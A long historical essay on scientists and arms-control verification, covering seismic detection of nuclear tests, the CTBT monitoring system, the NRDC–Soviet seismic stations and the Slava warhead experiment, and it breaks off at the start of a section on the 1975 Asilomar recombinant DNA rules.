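In 1958 the experts relied on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at distant stations should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should first move down at some stations. The method turned out to be very unreliable, because the first wave often grows so gradually out of the background noise that it is impossible to see which way the ground moved first.

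A simpler test is the event's location. Nobody can drill 30 kilometres down to plant a bomb, so anything deeper than that must be an earthquake. By one estimate that Richards and Zavales cite, depth and distance from land are enough to identify 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or above as earthquakes. Calculating depth accurately requires good knowledge of the local rock. When the United States exploded a bomb 350 metres down in New Mexico in 1961, seismologists calculated a depth of about 130 kilometres, which would have wrongly identified the explosion as an earthquake.

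For the remaining 10 per cent, seismologists compare body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which spread along the outside. Explosions produce much weaker surface waves than shallow earthquakes do. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in wave size. An American test in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong body waves would have had one of about 6.1. In Nevada the average gap was 0.8 units, or slightly more than sixfold. Researchers published much of this work in 1963 or later, too late for the first round of test-ban negotiations.

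### How much a cavity could hide

The body-wave magnitude also gives an estimate of the yield. For explosions in the hard rock of the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, seismologists published this formula in 1992:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a one-kiloton test has a magnitude of 4.45. Muffling lowers the magnitude by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which it weakens the signal. A factor of 70, which lies between the Berkner panel's estimate and Latter's, reduces the magnitude by 1.85, to 2.60. Latter's factor of 300 reduces it by 2.48, to 1.97.

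The formula also gives a test's size from its magnitude. If a network can detect everything above magnitude 3, the last column below gives the largest test that would go undetected.

| Signal weakened by | Magnitude lost | Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | Largest test below magnitude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No muffling | 0 | 4.45 | 0.01 kilotons |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.45 | 0.25 kilotons |
| 70 | 1.85 | 2.60 | 3.4 kilotons |
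| 300 | 2.48 | 1.97 | 23 kilotons |

The dispute over the factor was therefore about whether a cheat could hide only a small experiment or a bomb bigger than the one dropped on Hiroshima. The figures are rough, since the formula may not hold for very small explosions. They also assume the cheat can dig the cavity, which has to be larger for a larger bomb. American experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported Latter's idea but found a factor below 300. In 1962 the United States planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started the cavity.

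The type of rock also affects a test's magnitude. In the wet volcanic rock of Nevada, a one-kiloton test has a magnitude of only about 3.9. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons, and the Soviet Union accepted the limit. That magnitude later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so the ban would have restricted the Soviet Union's future test site much more than the American one.

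Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a test ban as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963. The treaty took nearly thirty more years. That delay is strong evidence that verification was never the only obstacle, though governments often argued as if it were.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists kept meeting in the meantime. In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a study by seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, who thought that 50 to 100 good stations could monitor a ban. Governments also sent experts to occasional meetings at the disarmament conference in Geneva. After one of these, in July 1973, two young researchers at the Swedish defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They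 wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments and a consistent agenda, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by an Italian member of the later group.

Sweden presented a plan to the conference in March 1976, and on 22 July the conference created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). The group's first task was to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the communication links between them and the centres that would analyse the data. Its mandate did not cover whether a test ban was desirable or how much cheating would be tolerable under a treaty, so the group could avoid the question that had caused so much trouble in 1959.

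Experts from 21 member states of the conference and six other countries came to at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union and all its Warsaw Pact allies except Romania missed the first session. China had joined by 1986. The group was open to every member of the conference, and to other countries on request. It needed the conference's approval for each session and reported back afterwards, but it chose its own leaders and organised its own work. Its first chairman was Ulf Ericsson of Sweden, and Dahlman succeeded him in 1983. Frode Ringdal of Norway was scientific secretary for all twenty years.

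Governments appointed the group's members, unlike the scientists at Pugwash, who took part as private citizens. The members were not negotiating a treaty. National institutions provided the stations, computers and staff, so the group could try out its ideas on a scale that no private network could have afforded.

### The three worldwide tests

The first full test took place in 1984. Each station measured the arrival time, size and period of the signals it detected and sent these numbers to data centres, mostly over the communication system that weather services used. Sending only numbers was practical, since the group had started out with telex links that carried about 80 bits a second, but it meant that analysts at the centres could not check the original recordings. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the recordings too, and in 1987 the group agreed to try it.

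The second test ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries and data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) openly described the problems. About 20 per cent of the reported signals arrived late, and analysts could not match more than half of them to any event. All four centres reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many European quarry blasts but covered Africa and South America poorly.

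The test also showed that full recordings considerably improved the lists of events, especially the estimates of depth. Arrays were good at detecting weak events, and stations in the quiet interiors of continents generally contributed far more than those on islands and coasts. For its next test, the group replaced the four centres with one, which removed the need to reconcile four sets of results.

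That test began full-scale operation in January 1995, a year after governments started negotiating a comprehensive test ban. The plan was for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, with a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia. More than 50 countries took part. The centre ran until February 2000. Its bulletins, which analysts reviewed after automatic processing, listed 99,212 events. The centre also began to receive data from other kinds of instrument, and by the end it had used data from more than 200 facilities.

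The third test gradually became the treaty's monitoring system. In its final report, which the Conference on Disarmament issued in August 1996, the group described dropping stations outside the treaty's planned network and encouraging countries with stations in it to join the test. The group also used the test to check the technical specifications for the new stations.

### What the treaty took from the group

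The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Its International Monitoring System closely follows the group's design, with primary and auxiliary seismic stations that must meet agreed standards, national data centres, and a single international centre in Vienna. Engineers transferred the software from Arlington to Vienna in stages, finishing in early 2002.

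Under the treaty, governments also decide whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. The international centre collects, analyses and distributes the data but does not accuse anyone. This suited the group's experience, since it had reported in 1991 that it had not yet examined how well its data could distinguish explosions from earthquakes, although its full title included the words "detect and identify". The arrangement keeps the technical staff out of political disputes, but countries without experienced seismologists have to rely on others to interpret the data.

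Many of the group's members later worked for the new organisation in Vienna or represented their governments on its verification working group. This matches the last step in Haas's account, although these experts started with an advantage because their governments had appointed them to the group.

The group's effect on the treaty as a whole is harder to judge. The timing fits a political explanation better than a technical one. Governments let the subject drop for most of the 1980s, while the group's work continued, and took it up seriously only after the Cold War. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990. Ringdal and colleagues themselves write that the negotiators were exploiting a window of political opportunity.

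The group's influence on the content of the treaty is much clearer. Besides seismology, the monitoring system uses underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies, largely because of the group. Governments included the other three without twenty years of similar preparation, so they could probably have agreed on some kind of seismic network without the group, but it would have been much less thoroughly tested. The other three networks also followed the model of the seismic one, so the group may have saved the negotiators time on all four.

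Most of the detailed histories come from people who worked in the group and have reason to be proud of it, but the documents support their accounts. The group published its plans and failures years before the treaty, and the parts of the design that survived are easy to trace.

### A working system without a treaty in force

The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. In June 2026 the CTBTO Youth Group (2026) still described the organisation in Vienna as a preparatory commission, whose job is to promote the treaty and have the monitoring system ready when the treaty takes effect.

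The treaty provides for a monitoring system of 337 facilities, including 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Ringdal and colleagues report that 303 of them had passed certification by November 2021, and in 2025 the Japan Geoscience Union put the share in operation at more than 90 per cent. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It has also provided data on the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2011 Fukushima accident, which gives governments a reason to fund it besides arms control.

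On-site inspection is the main part of the system still missing, because no one can demand a visit under a treaty that is not in force. Seismology can show that something exploded, but a small muffled test might leave enough doubt that inspectors would have to look for radioactive traces. The treaty text settles the question of inspection, which divided the experts in 1958, but governments have not yet allowed anyone to use those provisions.

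Other arms controllers have treated the group as a model. VERTIC (2019), an organisation that specialises in verification, designed four regional consultations on whether to set up a similar group for nuclear disarmament. Such a group is attractive because scientists could begin work before governments were ready to negotiate, as the seismologists did. But the seismologists had permission, money and data from governments that had not yet agreed to stop testing. Those governments were willing to support the work because it committed them to nothing and improved their ability to monitor one another's tests.

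The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* warns that the monitoring system may not be sustainable indefinitely if the treaty does not enter into force. It suggests that governments consider separating the system from the treaty, while acknowledging that this would be undesirable and politically damaging. Separation could protect the stations if the treaty failed, but it would also let governments keep the data while giving up on the ban, and there would still be no inspections.

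## American and Soviet scientists at nuclear sites, 1983 to 1994

In July 1986, while the Geneva seismologists were preparing their second worldwide test, an American environmental group set up a seismic station about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site. The group had no official mandate and raised its own money. Three years later, scientists working with the group placed a radiation detector less than a metre from a Soviet nuclear warhead. This was the closest private scientists came to verifying arms control themselves during the Cold War.

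*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is a detailed and mostly accurate account by three of the physicists involved, but it focuses on the scientists. Soviet documents and reports from the 1980s show more clearly how often ministers, generals or the Soviet leader himself had to agree before the scientists could proceed.

### The scientists and their organisations

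In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a partly space-based defence against nuclear missiles. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, responded by founding the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Around 1980 he had taken part in a Communist Party review that rejected a plan for Soviet interceptors in orbit as too costly and vulnerable. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's Space Research Institute and later chaired the committee, led studies advising the government to develop cheap countermeasures rather than copy the American programme.

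The committee also wrote to American scientists to ask whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project to pursue nuclear disarmament, replied that it wanted to strengthen the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Its leaders, including the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, flew to Moscow that November, and the two groups began to visit each other regularly.

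A more official channel already existed through the US National Academy of Sciences, which had recently set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control. Its members included Richard Garwin and other physicists who had long advised the government on nuclear weapons. Velikhov became chairman of the committee's Soviet counterpart in 1982.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) was an environmental group that raised money from foundations and the public. Its nuclear specialist was the physicist Thomas Cochran. In 1986 the NRDC became the American partner of the Soviet Academy. The Soviet government directed the Academy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* pointed out, so the partnership was private only on the American side.

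Unlike his American colleagues, Velikhov also had access to the top of his own government. In December 1984 he accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising member of the party leadership, on a trip to Britain. Gorbachev took power three months later, and Velikhov became one of his close advisers.

### Getting permission for the stations

Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. Reagan declined, citing doubts about verification. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions and said, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it."

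*How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), a tribute written after Velikhov's death, reports that he told von Hippel in Copenhagen that the Soviet Union would be willing to let a foreign group put seismometers around the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. If this account is right, Velikhov already had some encouragement from his superiors or was confident of getting it.

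Cochran had been working on a similar idea. On 22 May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow that Velikhov and von Hippel had organised, he proposed joint stations around the main test site in each country. Velikhov sought government approval over the weekend, and by 28 May he and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, had signed an agreement.

The 2026 account first dates this workshop to May 1986, but later says that a congressional aide, Christopher Paine, attended it in May 1985. The 1985 date must be a mistake, though von Hippel and colleagues repeated it in the print edition. Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) dates his proposal to May 1986, and NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the same month for the agreement. In May 1985 Gorbachev had not yet stopped testing, so there was no moratorium to verify.

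The weekend approval was also incomplete, since Cochran said in 1987 that it covered the "basic idea". The Communist Party Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), which formally approved the project, is dated 9 July, the day the joint team set up its first station. The resolution endorsed a memo of 25 June signed by six senior figures, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. It put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and ordered the party's propaganda department to arrange an interview with him in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations.

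*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman 2010), which draws on papers kept by a Central Committee official, reports that the Soviet military strongly opposed the project. The tribute to Velikhov also mentions strong opposition in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Speed probably helped, because the American seismologists had been in Moscow since 4 July and a refusal would have meant publicly sending them home.

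NRDC also needed a US export licence for the seismometers, which it obtained in little more than a week. Von Hippel and colleagues say that DeWind's connections in the Reagan administration helped. NRDC reported quiet help from within the executive branch, even though Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly criticised the project. It raised about $1 million in three weeks and expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

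The administration was much less willing to let Soviet scientists into Nevada. It would not let them visit the proposed station sites unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method that estimated an explosion's size from the speed of its shock wave, measured with a cable buried close to the bomb. The Soviet government refused, saying the method had nothing to do with verifying a complete test ban. In November 1986 Soviet seismologists were allowed seven days in the United States and had to choose the Nevada sites from maps, slides and rock samples in California. Cochran complained that American scientists were freer to do research in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues in the United States. NRDC set up its three permanent Nevada stations in April 1988.

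### What the stations measured

By the end of August 1986 the joint team had stations at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. The team first used surface instruments, many on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. The Soviet side then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep for more sensitive seismometers, to avoid most of the surface noise. These seismometers could record higher frequencies than seismologists normally used for earthquakes, and the team hoped they would make small or muffled explosions easier to recognise.

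The stations soon provided evidence on whether the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty set on underground tests. US officials claimed that it probably had, based on their estimates of test sizes from distant recordings. But seismic waves lose less energy under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, which makes Soviet tests look bigger than equal American ones. By the magnitude formula for the Soviet site, overlooking a magnitude difference of 0.2 would make a 150-kiloton test look like one of about 280 kilotons.

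The joint stations made it possible to measure the difference. A wave travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan loses as much energy as one going the other way, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. Recordings made near Semipalatinsk of American tests therefore showed how much energy the waves lost on the way. Cochran said in April 1987 that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance, and acknowledged that other seismologists had already largely refuted the accusation.

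The stations did not record Soviet tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, it required the team to shut the stations down for each explosion. A military officer flew to each station a few days before the test, had the instruments sealed, and returned the day after. Because the team had trouble getting back to the sites, the stations did not operate for about half of the first two months.

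Hoffman writes that the original agreement had specified these shutdowns to satisfy the military, but reports from the time suggest the question was still open. In July 1986, the Los Angeles Times reported that Moscow had not decided whether to let the Americans record any future Soviet tests. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data*, from November 1987, also describes the issue as unresolved, though the two sides had signed a memorandum saying the research did not require recordings of nuclear tests.

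Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little harm, since the aim was to show that scientists could confirm the absence of secret tests. The shutdowns also unexpectedly gave NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests that would previously have gone unannounced. But monitoring is not independent if the government being monitored can switch off the instruments. Under a real test ban, though, a sudden order to shut them down would at least have been suspicious.

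In September 1987 the Soviet side set off three chemical explosions near the test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20. They were meant to produce seismic signals about as strong as those from a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled in a large cavity. All three stations picked up strong high-frequency signals. By luck, waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand arrived barely a minute before those from one of the explosions, and the two signals looked clearly different on the recordings.

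Charles Archambeau, the project's chief seismologist, concluded that the network could detect a muffled one-kiloton test from well over 1,000 kilometres away. He was extrapolating, since the three stations were no more than about 200 kilometres from the site. He had also argued before the experiment that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify compliance with a ban on tests above one kiloton. A second agreement, in June 1987, provided for five stations more than 1,000 kilometres away, which would be allowed to record Soviet tests and would contribute to the Geneva group's next data exchange.

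### The House vote and the six years after it

On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the project's first seismogram on the floor of the US House of Representatives. The House then voted to cut off money for nuclear tests above one kiloton for a year from January 1987, provided that the Soviet Union did not test either. This was the first binding moratorium on testing that the House had passed.

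NRDC said the project had impressed several important moderates, including Les Aspin, as a possible sign that the Soviet attitude to verification had changed. The timing is consistent with this, but the measure did not originate with the stations. Paine, who worked for Markey, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that they had decided to concentrate on testing in early 1986, before the Moscow workshop. He emphasises that the measure depended on Soviet restraint, which made it harder to dismiss as unilateral disarmament. Even campaigners for a test ban had thought it had no chance. It is reasonable to credit the stations with some of the votes, but hard to say how many.

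House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure in October, days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland. Congress did not pass a moratorium until 1992, when President George H. W. Bush signed a law that also required the government to negotiate a complete ban. The law allowed up to 15 more tests for safety and reliability and would end American testing by October 1996 if other countries had stopped. The Clinton administration did not conduct any of these tests.

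The Soviet Union conducted its last test in 1990 and no longer existed by 1992, so Congress had much less to fear from a moratorium than in 1986. The stations had removed verification as an argument against stopping, but they could do little about officials who wanted to keep testing for other reasons. Cochran thought the Reagan administration was using verification to deflect pressure for a ban.

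The project may have had more effect on official talks about verification. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to negotiate on testing in stages, starting with better ways to verify the existing limits. Physics Today suggested that the stations might have helped. An abstract in the programme of iCHSTM (2013), a history of science congress, credits the joint experiments with breaking the ice where politicians had failed. But the agreement also met an American demand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, monitoring teams would be able to choose between seismic instruments and CORRTEX.

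### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In February 1987 Velikhov tried to open another secret site, Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had lasers there that could attack satellites, and Velikhov suggested that Gorbachev invite Americans to see for themselves. Central Committee staff objected that the visitors would quickly realise how old the equipment was, and the committee turned him down within five days.

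That September, three members of Congress came to see the seismic stations, along with Cochran and reporters, and Velikhov got permission to take them to a large unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 missile-defence treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. This one was far inland, and the Reagan administration regarded it as the clearest Soviet violation of the treaty.

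The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs. They concluded that the radar would violate the treaty if it ever operated, but that it was badly suited to directing interceptors, the use the Pentagon feared. Its wavelength was too long, and it had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions. One congressman said that the generals who built such a shoddy installation should be court-martialled. The Soviet hosts resented this, and a leading scientist compared the Americans to guests who go home and tell everyone that your toilets are dirty.

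The two governments learned little from the visit. In a secret report of June 1986, the CIA had correctly identified the radar's purpose as early warning. In December a Central Committee official, Vitaly Katayev, had admitted in an internal memo that the radar broke the treaty. But the public and most members of Congress had seen neither document, and the visit made it harder for either government to stick to its official story.

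A month later, Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, insisted that the radar be torn down. In November 1987 senior Soviet officials were still suggesting that Moscow try to get something in return, and Shevardnadze did not publicly admit the violation until 1989. Hoffman describes the admission as one of the rewards of Velikhov's campaign for openness. American pressure, which had started before the visit and continued for two years after it, could explain the admission just as easily.

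### The warhead on the cruiser *Slava*

By then, negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons had run into trouble over cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines. The Soviet government wanted to limit those with nuclear warheads. The US government, which was ahead in deploying them, replied that verification would be impossible because the missiles were small and easy to hide, and also came in a conventional version. The US Navy refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons and did not want Soviet inspectors on board.

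Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in December 1987 to try out methods of verification, but no trial followed. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) recalls that he and Velikhov decided on a flight back from Nevada in April 1988 to run their own. Sagdeev also wanted to disprove a Soviet institute director's claim that instruments could detect warheads from kilometres away. *Detecting nuclear warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a joint study by Sagdeev's committee and the Federation of American Scientists, put the limit for an ordinary unshielded warhead at tens of metres.

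Before spending $70,000 on detectors, Cochran asked Velikhov to promise that he could use them on a real warhead. Velikhov promised, but only Gorbachev could guarantee it. Yuli Khariton, the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory, later told von Hippel that he had strenuously objected to the warhead's release, but Gorbachev had ordered it anyway.

On 5 July 1989, the cruiser *Slava* was anchored off Yalta with one nuclear-armed cruise missile on board. Seven teams had instruments ready, and the observers included three members of Congress, American reporters and the KGB. The American scientists put a germanium detector on top of the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and this type of detector can distinguish energies that are very close together. It clearly registered uranium-235 and plutonium-239,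 the materials that make a nuclear explosion possible. A KGB officer was there to enforce a ten-minute limit, but the Americans collected data for about 24 minutes by adding time for setup and calibration.

The Soviet physicists used a large neutron detector strapped to a helicopter. Weapons plutonium contains a little plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons as its atoms split spontaneously. The helicopter flew slowly past the ship, and the operators compared the neutron count along each section with the natural background. To avoid false alarms, they ignored any excess smaller than three times the usual random variation.

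Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) published the counts from two helicopter passes. At about 30 metres, the section with the missile gave 6.9 counts a second above background, well over the threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it gave 2.9, just over the threshold of 2.7. This second pass is the source of the often repeated claim that the detector worked at 70 metres. The neutron signal falls roughly with the square of the distance, so the first result implies an excess of only about 1.1 counts a second at 76 metres. Fetter and von Hippel (1990) likewise put the signal at about one neutron a second. Random variation may have pushed the count over the threshold. The detector found the right part of the ship both times, in under ten seconds, but a single pass at each distance is little evidence of how often it would succeed.

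The Soviet team also disclosed that the Soviet navy had flown the same system past American ships in 1978 and 1979 and found nuclear weapons on several. The US Navy apparently could not reliably hide from the Soviet Union whether its ships carried nuclear weapons, although it kept this secret from the American public and US allies.

Two other Soviet instruments failed to find the warhead, and one of them detected only the slight natural radioactivity of the ship's steel. The scientists agreed afterwards that shielding or a nearby reactor could hide a warhead from the methods that did work. The *Slava* was an easy case because its launcher was unshielded and stood in the open above deck.

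The experiment therefore answered only part of the American objection. It showed that inspectors could tell whether a missile in a known, accessible launcher was nuclear, but it did not help them find missiles hidden below deck or in a warehouse on shore. Finding hidden missiles was the harder problem for anyone trying to limit the total number.

The measurements also raised the question of how much an inspection reveals about a weapon. The American team concluded that its data revealed no sensitive design details, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Cochran was told that scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California had worked out the warhead's general type by comparing the data with American designs. He thought this was harmless, though a weapons designer might reasonably have been more cautious.

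Soon after the experiment, Cochran told General Colin Powell, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Soviets might store their ships' tactical nuclear weapons on shore if the Americans did too. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989, partly because nobody had yet found an effective way to verify it. In September 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would remove those weapons from its surface ships. Gorbachev made a similar pledge eight days later, and neither side asked for verification. The failed coup in Moscow that August had made American leaders much more worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, which explains Bush's decision better than detection technology does.

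The *Slava* experiment is still a rare source of real data. When the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space, Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) used the experiment to explain how anyone might detect a warhead inside a satellite.

### Past plutonium and surplus uranium

Within days of the experiment, Velikhov took the Americans to two more secret sites. At Sary Shagan, where he had failed to get them in 1987, they found old, low-powered lasers that had never detected a reflection from a satellite. The other site was a plutonium complex in the Urals, where the Soviet Union was beginning to shut down the reactors. In 1994 Russia and the United States agreed to end plutonium production for weapons, and von Hippel and colleagues trace that agreement to this visit. But both countries had more plutonium than they needed,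 so they had good reason to stop anyway.

The scientists also worked on how to verify the destruction of warheads. When Congress ordered the US Department of Energy to study this, the department questioned what the scientists' method would achieve, but did not dispute that method. It raised the question because nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had, and a country could destroy a thousand under inspection while keeping another thousand hidden.

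Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland, who had taken part in the *Slava* experiment, worked out a partial answer. Most of the plutonium in both arsenals came from reactors built around blocks of graphite. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also hit the graphite and convert trace impurities from one isotope to another. By measuring those isotopes, inspectors can estimate how many neutrons passed through the graphite, and from that how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. They can then compare the estimate with the government's declared total. A US government laboratory later confirmed that this "nuclear archaeology" was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it.

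Much of this research appeared in *Science & Global Security*, a joint US–Soviet journal that Sagdeev proposed and launched in 1989 with von Hippel and Harold Feiveson of Princeton. Its first volume had papers by mixed American and Soviet teams on detecting warheads and on the materials inside them. The journal, which is still published, gave scientists from both countries a place to publish calculations that anyone could check.

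The idea with the largest practical result came from Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written about uranium markets. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, he approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, and suggested diluting the uranium from surplus warheads and selling it as fuel for American power stations. Neff later recalled offering to take 500 tons, as a high guess at the surplus. The Soviet Union needed money, and the Americans did not want unpaid nuclear workers selling bomb material to someone else. Neff published the proposal in the *New York Times* on 24 October.

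According to *Energy from Bombs*, an article in Science and Global Security, the US State and Energy departments used the same figure in the summer of 1992, when they drew up a plan to buy 500 tons of highly enriched uranium. Pavlov and Rybachenkov report in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* that the two governments signed a 20-year agreement for that amount in February 1993. State-run companies signed the contract in January 1994. By 2013 they had turned the 500 tons, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, into more than 14,000 tons of fuel, and Russia had earned about $17 billion.

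*Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, by Neff, credits the Bush administration with starting the programme in 1992, and the dates confirm this. Von Hippel and colleagues emphasise the support of Clinton administration officials. Neff kept working on the deal for years. He gave the Russian minister points to put in a letter to the State Department, and publicly criticised American decisions that threatened the purchase.

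Of the proposals in this period, Neff's can be traced most clearly from a scientist to a government agreement. Soviet enriched uranium was already reaching Western markets, so someone else might also have thought of selling the contents of warheads. But his article came first, and officials were working on the same quantity within a year. The proposal succeeded largely because both governments gained from it at once, and neither had to accept a risk that its military opposed.

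### What the scientists added to Gorbachev's policy

Under a different leader, a scientist with Velikhov's ideas would probably not have gained access to Semipalatinsk. Before Velikhov spoke in Copenhagen, Gorbachev had already stopped nuclear testing and declared that verification would not be an obstacle to a ban. He later overruled Khariton about the warhead. When the party leadership refused permission, as it did over Sary Shagan in 1987, Velikhov had to wait. Cochran lists Gorbachev first among the Russians who made the demonstrations possible.

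It is less clear that Gorbachev could have done the same without the scientists. Reagan had refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium, so an offer to admit official American monitors might well have gone unanswered, but a private group could accept. Von Hippel (2013) writes in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that the Soviet scientists looked for American partners because they knew their initiatives also had to work in Washington. NRDC had the technical staff to make the offer credible, and it knew how to get members of Congress and reporters to watch. The party's order for television coverage suggests that Soviet leaders understood the value of that attention.

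Jonathan Berger, who led the American field team, also suspected that the Soviets had more than scientific motives. He told the Los Angeles Times (*2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*) that this did not prevent useful experiments. He was right, because the Politburo's aims did not affect the quality of the recordings.

Scientists may also have changed what Gorbachev wanted. The Soviet government had refused to make deep cuts in its missiles unless the United States kept to the 1972 limits on missile defence. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had just returned from internal exile, argued at a forum in Moscow that this condition was unnecessary because space weapons would be easy to defeat. Velikhov and Sagdeev had been telling Gorbachev the same thing. Von Hippel and colleagues, who were friends and allies of the people they credit,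 write in their tribute that Sakharov's speech helped persuade the Politburo to drop the condition. Gorbachev had economic reasons to want cuts anyway, but the condition had stood in the way of an agreement he wanted, and the physicists gave him a technical argument for dropping it.

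## Biologists, the 1975 Asilomar meeting and a weapons ban without inspection

In the 1970s biologists took part in two attempts to control their own science. Molecular biologists wrote safety rules for a new kind of experiment, and the agencies that funded the research enforced them. Other biologists helped bring about a treaty banning biological weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

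### The pause and the Asilomar rules

By 1973 researchers could cut DNA from one organism, join it to a small carrier called a vector, and put the result into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying this "recombinant" DNA might cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already postponed a plan to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, because the virus caused tumours in rodents and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

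In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance, and the other would use DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and had a good deal to lose from a pause. The letter had no legal force, but laboratories seem to have respected it.

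The committee also called for an international meeting. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, this took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. About 140 people came, most of them biologists. They had to decide whether the pause should end, and they agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment:

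| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria and vectors | DNA from mammals and birds |
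| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, thoroughly tested bacteria and vectors | Making the more dangerous human pathogens resistant to drugs |

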